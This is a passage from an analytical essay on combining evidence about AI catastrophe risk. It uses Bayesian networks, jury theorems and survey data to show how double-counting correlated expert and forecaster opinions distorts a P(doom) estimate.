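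### How much this changes Robins's estimate

*My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* uses factors of 0.75 for history, 0.2 for the superforecasters and 0.6 for insiders. Even when the correlation is unknown, we can try different overlaps and see how each changes the answer. In the table, each combined factor multiplies the odds of Robins's 30.63% baseline.

| Assumption | Combined factor | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
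| The three factors are independent | 0.09 | 3.8% |
| The 0.2 already contains the 0.75 | 0.12 | 5.0% |
| The 0.2 already contains the 0.6 | 0.15 | 6.2% |
| The 0.2 already contains both | 0.2 | 8.1% |
| The factors are independent, but the 0.2 should be 0.5 | 0.225 | 9.0% |
| The superforecasters add nothing to the baseline | 0.45 | 16.6% |

If the superforecasters had already taken full account of history and insiders' behavior, as in the fourth row, Robins's estimate more than doubles, from 3.8% to 8.1%. The correct estimate could also be below 3.8%, because pieces of dependent evidence sometimes reinforce each other instead of overlapping, but Robins gives no reason to expect that here.

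Changing the 0.2 to 0.5 affects the estimate slightly more than removing all the overlap between the three factors. The 0.2 means that superforecasters would be five times as likely to give such a low number if AI doesn't cause doom as if it does, and 0.5 would reduce that to twice as likely. It's hard to see what evidence could settle which value is right.

On the log scale, the overlap in the fourth row amounts to 1.15 doublings, and raising the factor from 0.2 to 0.5 amounts to 1.32. Robins raised this factor from 0.2 to 0.4, a full doubling, during one debate. His baseline rose by about 0.7 doublings between June 2025 and his revised estimate of August 2026. Double counting is a serious error in his calculation, but it's no larger than his uncertainty about a single input, so removing it wouldn't make the result precise.

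The last row is an extreme case, for someone who has weighed the arguments and thinks the superforecasters' number adds no further information. Its figure is the highest in the table, so the overlap between the superforecasters and the baseline could matter more than the overlap among the three factors.

Kahn's model would treat the baseline differently, because its starting probability stands for background information that everybody shares. Anyone with their own views counts as another expert, with a weight that depends on how much they overlap with the others. If the shared starting point were 10%, Robins's 30.63% would amount to a likelihood ratio of about 4, which would need discounting like the others. But nobody agrees on the shared starting point for a question like this.

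The equal-source formula is unsuitable for Robins's factors. With three sources and r = 0.3, each log ratio gets a weight of 0.625, and the combined factor is 0.22. This lowers the estimate less than the superforecasters' 0.2 would by itself, so adding two more reasons for optimism would have raised Robins's P(doom). With r = 1, the combined factor would be 0.45 and P(doom) would be 16.5%.

Those results would make sense if three equally well-informed people had studied the same question and arrived at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6, because the 0.75 and 0.6 would then be reasons to doubt the 0.2. But Robins's 0.75 is a weaker piece of evidence about something else, not a rival opinion about what the superforecasters know. If the superforecasters have already used it, the right thing to do is drop it and leave the 0.2 unchanged.

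Kahn's general model allows for sources that differ in accuracy. Suppose one calibrated source holds four equal pieces of information and another holds one of the same four. The second adds nothing to the first, so the model gives it a weight of zero. Yet the correlation between them is only 0.5, and two equally good sources with that correlation would be equivalent to 1.33 independent ones. Working out the discount for Robins's factors therefore requires knowing which information went into each factor, as well as an estimate of how strongly the factors correlate.

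## Should the separate factors be replaced by one causal model?

A Bayesian network is a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities attached. Unlike a correlation, it records which information went into each of Robins's three factors, and you can use it to calculate the joint weight of all the evidence. To draw one, Robins would have had to decide whether the superforecasters' estimate already reflected the failed prophecies of the past, which multiplying 0.75 by 0.2 doesn't require.

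### How to read the arrows

The AI researcher Judea Pearl developed a detailed formalism for these diagrams in 1988, according to Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010). In the simplest kind of network, each node represents something that may be true or false, such as whether a patient has flu. An arrow from one node to another means that the first, called the "parent" of the second, directly affects it. The arrows cannot form a loop.

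The missing arrows matter as much as the drawn ones, because they imply that once you know the state of a node's parents, you can learn more about that node only from nodes downstream of it. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) illustrates this rule with a patient whose flu can cause a sore throat and a fever. There is an arrow from flu to each symptom and none between the symptoms. The symptoms are correlated, like the two crash experts' reports, but flu "screens off" one from the other, meaning that once you know the patient has flu, the sore throat gives no further information about the fever. If a sore throat could also cause a fever directly, the network would need an arrow from one to the other, and the symptoms would no longer be independent given flu.

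By contrast, two causes of the same effect can be independent until you know the effect has occurred. For example, a car won't start if the battery is flat or the tank is empty. Normally you can't learn anything about the battery from the fuel gauge. But once the car has failed to start, an empty tank gives you less reason to suspect the battery. This is called explaining away.

### Two alarming reports from one body of evidence

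One possible network has five nodes. Danger affects the technical evidence, which affects both what outside experts think and whether an insider speaks up. Incentives at AI companies affect only whether the insider speaks up.

D → E → X

E → W ← I

All the numbers are made up.

| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| D: advanced AI is dangerous | 30% |
| E: the technical evidence is alarming | 70% if D, 30% if not |
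| X: outside experts are alarmed | 80% if E, 20% if not |
| W: an insider warns, where companies punish warnings (I) | 30% if E, 2% if not |
| W: an insider warns, where companies reward warnings (I) | 80% if E, 50% if not |

D, the node at the top, has to be a fact about the technology today, for example that current methods can't keep very capable systems under control. It can't be the catastrophe itself, because a catastrophe in 2040 can't affect what researchers find in 2026.

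In a world where companies punish warnings, the experts are alarmed with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 if AI is dangerous and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 if it isn't. Their alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.62 / 0.38 = 1.63. The same calculation for the insider gives 0.216 / 0.104 = 2.08. Someone who multiplies the two ratios gets 3.39 and raises their probability that AI is dangerous from 30% to 59%.

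To get the joint ratio, we need the probability that the expert is alarmed and the insider gives a warning, first if AI is dangerous and then if it isn't. If AI is dangerous, either the evidence is alarming and both react to it (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.168), or it isn't and both raise a false alarm (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0012), for a total of 0.1692. If AI isn't dangerous, the same two cases add up to 0.0748. The ratio is 2.26, so the correct probability that AI is dangerous is 49%.

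| What you learn | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts are alarmed | 1.63 | 41% |
| An insider warns despite the penalty | 2.08 | 47% |
| Both, multiplying the ratios | 3.39 | 59% |
| Both, using the network | 2.26 | 49% |
| The evidence itself is alarming | 2.33 | 50% |

After hearing from both, you can be 98% sure that the technical evidence is alarming. But neither report helps you tell whether the evidence is right, and in this example it looks alarming 30% of the time even when there is no danger.

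### The ceiling

The last row of the table is an upper limit. If you inspected the evidence yourself and saw that it was alarming, your ratio would be 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 and your estimate would be exactly 50%. No number of reports derived from E alone can raise it above 50%. Bara proves more generally that reports based solely on one body of evidence can't together contain more information about the truth than the evidence itself.

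More reports still move the combined likelihood ratio closer to the limit. One alarmed expert gives a ratio of 1.63, two give 2.09, three give 2.27, and ten give 2.33 to two decimal places. Multiplying ten separate ratios of 1.63 instead gives 134, which would raise a probability of 30% to 98%.

The limit would be higher if there were a third grade of evidence, overwhelming evidence, and only that grade alarmed nearly everybody. Unanimous alarm would then suggest that the evidence was overwhelming, and the limit would be the ratio for evidence of that strength. Even so, the experts together can't provide stronger evidence than the strongest they might have seen.

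Dietrich and List found the same limit in juries. They were responding to Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and that the votes are independent once the truth is fixed. Under those assumptions, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. This is hard to believe of a real trial, because the jurors all see the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a larger jury is no less likely to be fooled by it.

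Condorcet's network has an arrow directly from guilt to each vote. Dietrich and List put the evidence in between, so that guilt affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. If you knew that the defendant was guilty and the first ten jurors had voted "not guilty", you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. In Condorcet's model, the first ten votes would not change your prediction for the eleventh.

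In the new network, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority provably approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. With the made-up numbers above, and experts who read the evidence correctly 80% of the time, one expert is right about the danger 62% of the time. A majority of eleven experts is right 69.5% of the time, and a larger jury can't raise that above 70%.

The second result is that a court that takes "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean at least a 95% probability of guilt may be unable to convict, however many jurors vote to do so. If a defendant's initial probability of guilt is 30%, and the evidence misleads 30% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, a unanimous vote by ten million jurors would raise that probability only to 50%. To reach 95%, the evidence would have to mislead no more than about 2% of the time.

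Near the ceiling, a few dissenters also make little difference. If eight of ten experts are alarmed, the joint ratio is 2.332, compared with 2.333 if all ten are. The two dissenters barely change how sure you are about the evidence, and the evidence is all the experts can tell you about.

Earlier work on dependent jurors mostly reached more hopeful conclusions. In models where jurors follow an opinion leader or belong to the same school of thought, a larger jury usually still approaches certainty, only more slowly, provided the votes aren't too highly correlated. Each juror in those models also has some connection to the truth that bypasses the others, which Dietrich and List's jurors lack.

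For AI risk, a lot depends on whether experts are more like these jurors or like witnesses who each saw something different. Having read different papers doesn't by itself make them witnesses. In their 2002 working paper, Dietrich and List allow each juror to notice only part of the evidence, and the ceiling still applies as long as everything they notice comes from the same limited pool. Unlike a trial, though, AI research keeps adding to the pool. An expert who runs a new experiment has her own source of evidence, so her opinion can make your estimate more accurate than the old ceiling allowed.

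### Where incentives belong

In this network, the incentives node has one arrow, which points to the insider's warning. A company is just as likely to treat critics harshly whether or not AI is dangerous, so learning only how it treats them has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves your estimate at 30%. That information does change how much a warning should shift your estimate.

Where companies reward warnings, an insider speaks up 80% of the time if the evidence is alarming and 50% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of a warning falls from 2.08 to 0.71 / 0.59 = 1.20. The warning is weaker evidence even if the wording is the same, because half of the insiders with nothing alarming to report would also have given it.

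| | Companies punish warnings | Not known, both equally likely | Companies reward warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider warns | 2.08 (47%) | 1.33 (36%) | 1.20 (34%) |
| The insider stays silent | 0.88 (27%) | 0.82 (26%) | 0.71 (23%) |

The top row is a case of explaining away. Suppose you hear a warning without knowing the incentives, and raise your estimate of the danger from 30% to 36%. If you then learn that the company pays people to raise concerns, you should lower your estimate to 34%, because the payment partly explains the warning. If you learn instead that it fires people for raising them, you should go up to 47%. Before the warning, neither discovery would have changed your estimate.

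The bottom row bears on Robins's factor of 0.6 for insiders who didn't seem worried. If insiders have a lot to lose by speaking up, most stay silent whatever they've seen, and here their silence has a ratio of only 0.88. Robins dropped that factor in 2026 after thinking of several other reasons why insiders might carry on quietly, such as rivals who wouldn't stop. He was explaining the silence away, although he didn't call it that. These numbers don't measure how real insiders behave.

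The insider's warning should not get a further factor for courage, because its ratio of 2.08 already includes the risk to her career. That risk is why only 2% of insiders would speak up without alarming evidence, and this low figure makes the warning informative. Compared with a world that rewards warnings, the penalty raises the ratio by a factor of 1.73. Applying that factor a second time would give a single warning a ratio of 3.58, which is impossible because the ceiling is 2.33.

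A separate factor for the penalty is correct only if the first factor left it out. Someone who gave the warning a factor of 1.33 before learning that the company punishes critics should then multiply it by 1.56, which again gives 2.08.

### Getting the same answer from separate factors

Multiplying factors still works as long as each factor is calculated given the earlier evidence, as the chain rule requires. Once we know that the experts are alarmed, an insider warns with probability 27.3% if AI is dangerous and 19.7% if it isn't. So the warning's factor should be 1.39 instead of 2.08, and 1.63 × 1.39 = 2.26, the same as the network gives.

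If you start with the insider instead, her warning gets the full 2.08 and the experts' alarm gets only 1.09, compared with 1.63 by itself. The experts' opinion hasn't changed, but it adds very little once you have counted the insider's warning. How much either report is worth depends on what you already know.

The network and the conditioned factors can both account for the same dependence between pieces of evidence, but they require different judgements. With factors, you have to estimate how much more probable an insider's warning is if AI is dangerous than if it isn't, *given that the experts are already alarmed*. That is awkward to estimate, and it's easy to forget the last condition. By the tenth piece of evidence, you have to take nine others as given. With a network, you estimate how often an insider would speak up if the evidence was bad and the company punished warnings. People can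 at least debate that estimate by comparing it with other industries.

A network also needs fewer numbers than a table covering every combination of its nodes. For five true-or-false nodes, the table has 31 independent entries, while the network above needs only ten because each missing arrow removes some. Leaving out an arrow assumes that one node does not directly affect another. If that assumption is false, the result is wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

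The strongest reason to use a network is that other people can see these assumptions. In the post, Robins never stated the assumption that the superforecasters hadn't already taken account of history, and a reader needed some probability theory to notice it. In a diagram, it would be a missing arrow between two labelled nodes. A network also handles facts that count on both sides, as the companies' haste did for Robins. Haste would be a single node with links to both what companies know and how well they check, and the calculation would give its overall effect.

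### How published models of AI risk handle dependence

Researchers have drawn diagrams of AI catastrophe for at least a decade. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016) uses fault trees, which trace a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. It also uses influence diagrams to show which interventions might prevent the disaster. All of its pathways involve an AI that repeatedly improves itself.

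*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is much broader. It builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk, and adds software that can take probability estimates. Its parts cover how people might build very capable AI, how fast that AI's abilities might grow, whether trained systems acquire goals of their own, what safety research could achieve, and how humans might lose control.

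In the project's diagrams, a claim that matters in several places appears as copies linked to one original node, so someone who doubts the claim enters that doubt only once. This guards against a common kind of double counting. For example, whether a capable AI would act as an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself, which affects how fast it might improve, which affects the chance of catastrophe. Someone who assessed these claims separately could lower their risk estimate at each step because they doubt that AI will be an agent, without noticing that they had counted the same doubt three times.

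But the MTAIR diagrams are about AI itself, and the parts listed in the MTAIR summary don't include what forecasters believe or what insiders say. The diagrams could have helped Robins organise his baseline, where he asked about capabilities and alignment, but not the three factors he multiplied it by. Their arrows also have a looser meaning than those in Pearl's causal networks, because one node may inform the estimate for another without causing it.

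Other models break a single outcome into steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) multiplies the conditional probabilities of many developments that it treats as necessary, such as inventing the right algorithms, which it estimates at 60%. This method still uses separate factors, but the conditional probabilities account for the dependence between them. The paper warns that such products can miss parallel routes to the same outcome. Networks handle parallel routes better because several arrows can lead into one node.

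*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes Bayesian networks as well suited to complex causal chains. A related paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses them to estimate yearly losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It divides an attack into stages taken from a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, assumes that the attack succeeds only if every stage does, and infers from this a form of independence between the stages. The paper acknowledges this assumption and presents the network as a way to state such assumptions so that researchers can relax them later.

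Relaxing the independence assumptions could change the answer a lot. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If one underlying skill decides all five, it succeeds 50% of the time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect something in between: a model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. The 3% would still be right if each 50% already assumed success in the earlier stages, but then each later stage should have a higher probability than it would if considered alone.

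If one cause makes every step towards a disaster more likely, treating the steps as independent makes the disaster look too improbable. This is the opposite of the error in the worked network, where treating two alarming reports as independent makes the danger look too probable. A P(doom) estimate can contain both errors, and they won't necessarily cancel.

Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues write that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Dropping that assumption can add many numbers to estimate. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has forty-five. Sometimes the correlations are so uncertain that adding them to the model defeats the purpose of including them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls Bayesian networks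 particularly promising for risks whose pathways overlap, but lists correlated failures across several AI systems as something researchers need better methods for.

### Invented numbers and disputed arrows

The main objection to a causal model of AI risk is that somebody has to make up the probabilities. The worked network gives 49% only because it uses 70% and 30% for the technical evidence. If the evidence were right 90% of the time instead of 70%, the answer would be 77%, and if it were right 60% of the time, the answer would be 39%. Both changes are at least as large as the ten-point change from not double-counting.

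Testing which number matters is still useful. If 10% of insiders raised false alarms instead of 2%, the answer would fall only from 49% to 46%. Someone who believed in this network should therefore spend little time on whistleblowers' motives and a lot on how often alarming technical evidence turns out to be wrong. Jackson and colleagues recommend this sort of test as a partial substitute for checking a model against events, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

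They also report that workshop participants doubted whether more detail was worth it when the data are so poor, since it may give a "false sense of accuracy". A node with two true-or-false parents needs four probabilities, one with five parents needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. Few people know enough about both AI and the relevant field to supply these numbers. If the same few people fill in the whole table, their shared opinions will affect every part of the network, and the arrows won't show this influence. Some researchers have tried using language models instead of experts, which is cheaper but has a similar problem, because the models' answers reflect their training data.

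People can disagree about which arrows belong in the model. Suppose the insider's warning was based on confidential test results that were as reliable as the public evidence but had separate errors. The two reports would then be independent given the truth, and 3.39 would be correct. Two people could therefore agree on the ratio for each report but reach different estimates, 49% and 59%, because they disagree about what the insider has seen.

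Reading the reports more closely can't settle whether they are independent. Bara gives the example of two identical reports, each 70% reliable, on a question that starts at 50%. The probability should rise to 70% if the second report is a copy of the first, and to 84.5% if the two are independent. No rule based only on the reports' contents can be right in both cases. Knowing where each report came from helps but doesn't prove they are independent, since two separate datasets may share a flaw that nobody recorded.

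The diagram above has no arrow from the incentives node to D, which is debatable too, because a company that punishes its critics may also cut corners on safety. With that arrow, harsh treatment of insiders would be evidence of danger even if nobody had given a warning.

Some influences also form loops. Experts read insiders' warnings, insiders read what experts write, and enough alarm from both might lead a government to act and so reduce the danger. A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop. You can avoid the loop by giving each node a date, so that this year's warnings affect next year's experts, but every extra year adds more probabilities to guess.

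Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging the results, as climate scientists do. They argue that we can be more confident if the models agree, but this is true only if the models are different enough. If three networks take their probabilities from the same panel of experts, their agreement should be discounted, just as it would be for three newspapers that ran the same wire story. Weather forecasters can also give more weight to the models that have predicted best, but models of AI catastrophe have no record of past predictions to compare.

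For an estimate like Robins's, the sensible compromise is to draw the network but leave out most of the numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that building a model can expose hidden assumptions and missing evidence before anyone adds numbers. Robins could have drawn arrows to the superforecasters from the arguments, the history of failed predictions and the public behaviour of AI companies, since the superforecasters probably knew about all three. He could then have kept his factors but asked what each of the others adds once the superforecasters' estimate is known.

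## Do AI experts and forecasters rely on the same information?

In the made-up network, outside experts' opinions are correlated only because the experts all read the same technical evidence. Real opinions can be correlated for other reasons too. Suppose ten researchers all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. They may have read the same papers, or nine may have taken the figure from the tenth. All ten may know different things but share a habit of reasoning that pushes their estimates up. Or whoever ran the survey may have asked only researchers who were worried about AI.

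Common evidence, copying, common methods or biases, and selection can all produce ten identical answers, but they call for different corrections. Copied answers add no evidence, and opinions based on the same evidence are subject to the ceiling from the worked network. A common bias remains even if everyone has separate evidence, and you won't notice it if you share it. Selection can produce agreement among people who have never influenced each other or read the same material. If a survey admits only people who put the risk above 10%, its median will be above 10% whether or not AI is dangerous, so observing such a median has a likelihood ratio of 1 however many people respond.

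### Copying

People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for their "timelines", meaning when they expect AI to match or overtake humans. Sam Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of those who answer have worked out their own. If so, people are adjusting to each other's views as if they were independent, when those views may all come from the same ten or so people. He suspected that discussions of P(doom) had a similar problem.

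Clarke then ran a survey, and *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports the answers of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people debate AI risk. Respondents named whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. They named themselves and the researcher Ajeya Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster, named after the funder Open Philanthropy, because they thought its members' views depended on similar assumptions or arguments.

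The respondents relied on a handful of people, though many also said they relied on their own judgement. The survey may overstate this independence. Anyone could answer, and commenters pointed out that people with their own views had more reason to, and that it's uncomfortable to admit to having none. The survey also records only whom respondents deferred to directly, so someone who defers to a friend who got her view from Cotra is counted under "everyone else".

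The survey is also four years old, and it covered timelines rather than catastrophe. Nobody appears to have published a newer survey of who defers to whom.

People can copy someone else's view without noticing. A commenter under Clarke's first post argued that when someone gives you technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away, you may think the reasons convinced you when you are really trusting the speaker. Another commenter remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach some threshold. When asked why, they said smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Although Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, a dozen people repeating his view still counted as only one source.

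Some later evidence suggests that opinions about risk depend on other people's opinions. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2023), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people which developments would most change their estimates. For both the sceptics and the worried participants, one highly informative development was whether their peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is probably not conformity. If people you trust change their minds, they may have learned something. But then a few people's new information could change a whole group's estimates, and counting each changed mind as separate evidence would count that information many times.

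Some surveys deliberately let participants influence each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Delphi method, in which experts work towards a consensus through repeated rounds of anonymous feedback. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues used it with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Feedback may well improve the answers, but if the experts agree after seeing it, their answers are not 272 independent pieces of evidence.

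### Selection

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field of existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The question wasn't restricted to AI. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, the mean 34% and the lowest 5%.

Readers objected that someone who thinks the danger is tiny is unlikely to build a career on it and then get invited to a summit about existential risk. The organisers had included a similar warning. One critic described organisers inviting people partly for their views, giving them memos by prominent members of the same circle, polling them, and presenting the result as what the field's leaders think. If so, the answers would reflect shared evidence and copying as well as selection. An organiser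 replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but agreed that an event about existential risk selects for a certain outlook.

The survey still deserves some weight despite this objection. Some attendees may have joined the field because they examined the evidence and found it alarming, in which case their concern carries some information about the evidence. But we can't tell from the 25% figure whether the evidence alarmed them or they were already alarmed before they examined it.

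The 2023 study openly selected its participants by opinion because Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to understand why thoughtful people disagree. They recruited eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and eleven concerned people whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. The sceptics' final median, which Robins used in 2025, was 0.12%. A high median was unlikely because the researchers had chosen this group for its low estimates.

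All eleven sceptics had taken part in an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the institute, gives a median of 0.38% for extinction among all 88 superforecasters who answered. Citing the 0.38% and the 0.12% as separate findings counts some of the same people twice.

| Study | Who answered | Event | Median |
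|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 88 superforecasters, 30 AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% and 12% |
| 2022 tournament | 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | 0.38% and 3% |
| 2023 study | 11 sceptics, 11 concerned | AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
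| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

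Surveys of "AI experts" can select different kinds of people. The 2022 experts gave a 12% probability to an event that the 2026 experts put at 2% or 10%, depending on how fast AI progresses. It would be surprising if experts had become less worried over four years in which AI advanced faster than forecasters expected. The wording may explain part of the difference, since the 2026 question sets out scenarios, but the 2022 experts also included researchers who specialise in existential risk, while the 2026 panel draws on AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

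### Common evidence

In the 2022 tournament, teams of superforecasters and experts spent months debating the risks, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but neither side persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't properly understood each other's arguments, and the 2023 study was designed to test this.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, including Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Each participant had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks and had to summarise that person's views. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both sides learned to summarise the other's views well.

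The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In log-odds, the gap between the groups shrank from 8.4 doublings to 7.7. The arguments did not cause all of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the same reason: politicians and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

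By the end, the two groups had most of the main arguments in common but still disagreed by a factor of more than 150, so what they had read can't explain much of the gap. The source of the reading material still matters to anyone who counts opinions. The sceptics read essays by Karnofsky, who was also among the people Clarke's respondents most often deferred to. A mistake in those essays could have affected people who never met.

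Events seem to bring forecasters closer together than debate does, at least on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, given nine months apart by the same 264 experts and superforecasters. On a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. The two groups also nearly agree on when AI will outperform top professionals at almost all non-physical work. Assuming that a majority of the panel recognises such a system before 2100, the median expert expects that recognition in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

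Both groups saw the same models come out in those nine months, and two groups that respond sensibly to the same news should move in the same direction. Someone who has already taken that news into account should therefore give the groups' agreement less weight.

### What lasting disagreement implies

The superforecasters and the worried experts are clearly not copies of each other. This doesn't make the people within each group independent.

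Suppose each group has eleven equally good members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, a made-up figure. By the formula for equally good sources, each group is equivalent to 1.8 independent people. If the two groups' errors are independent of each other, the groups together are equivalent to 3.7 independent people. Knowing that the groups are separate would double the weight their opinions deserve, but 3.7 is still far fewer than the 22 actual members.

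The size of the gap suggests that large shared errors do occur. The two sides' final medians in 2023 were 7.7 doublings of the odds apart, so at least one of them was 3.8 doublings or more from whatever probability best fits the evidence both sides had discussed. That median's odds were therefore wrong by a factor of 14 or more, and at least half of that group was off by at least that much in the same direction.

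The researchers sorted people by opinion, and splitting any crowd into low and high estimates makes each half seem to have a shared error, even if everyone made up their mind alone. The 2022 tournament is a better test because it grouped people by expertise and forecasting record instead of by their views on AI. The groups' median estimates for extinction were 3 doublings of the odds apart, so at least one group was off by at least 1.5 doublings, a factor of nearly 3. That shared error is smaller, but it applies to dozens of people.

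Disagreement within a group doesn't rule out a shared error either. The sceptics' final answers ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a wider range on the log scale than the distance between the two groups' medians, so they obviously weren't copying each other's numbers. But an error that all eleven shared would shift the whole range up or down without changing its width, and you couldn't detect it without knowing the right answer.

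### Common methods and biases

If the two sides knew the same arguments and weren't copying each other, they must have weighed the arguments differently. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other species once humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments of this kind.

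Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected powerful AI, and much of their dispute was about how soon it would transform the world. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

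The sceptics' assumption of slow change may partly reflect how people become superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that Good Judgment Inc. adds the most accurate forecasters from its geopolitical tournament to the pool of superforecasters. Questions in one of the company's projects stayed open for 214 days on average, and expecting little change is often a good strategy over such short periods. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Selecting people for success on short-term questions may therefore select for a shared habit of expecting little change, and nobody knows how well that habit works over eighty years. The concerned group's analogy with extinct species is no better tested as a way to forecast technology.

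The wording of a question can also bias everyone who answers it. The 2022 tournament included an experiment in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Wording may affect experts and superforecasters less. Asking more people the percentage version would have made the 5% look more precise without reducing the bias from the wording.

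### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress on the four AI questions, superforecasters more so than experts. Three of these questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and the fourth was the Mathematical Olympiad question that made Robins trust superforecasters less.

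| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

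The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who was wrong about that would probably miss all four. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore double count the evidence in the experts' favour. If the four outcomes amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3.

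The two groups also made similar mistakes outside AI. Both expected clean hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and both expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. So the groups can err in the same direction even though they disagree about catastrophe.

A more recent forecast shows how close their answers can be. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest such task when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before it closed. All three groups may have extended the same published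 trend, in which case their agreement added little evidence beyond the trend itself.

But these errors are not perfectly correlated. The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. If everyone had made the same errors, the median would have been no better than any single forecast. Even so, the median didn't beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

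### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

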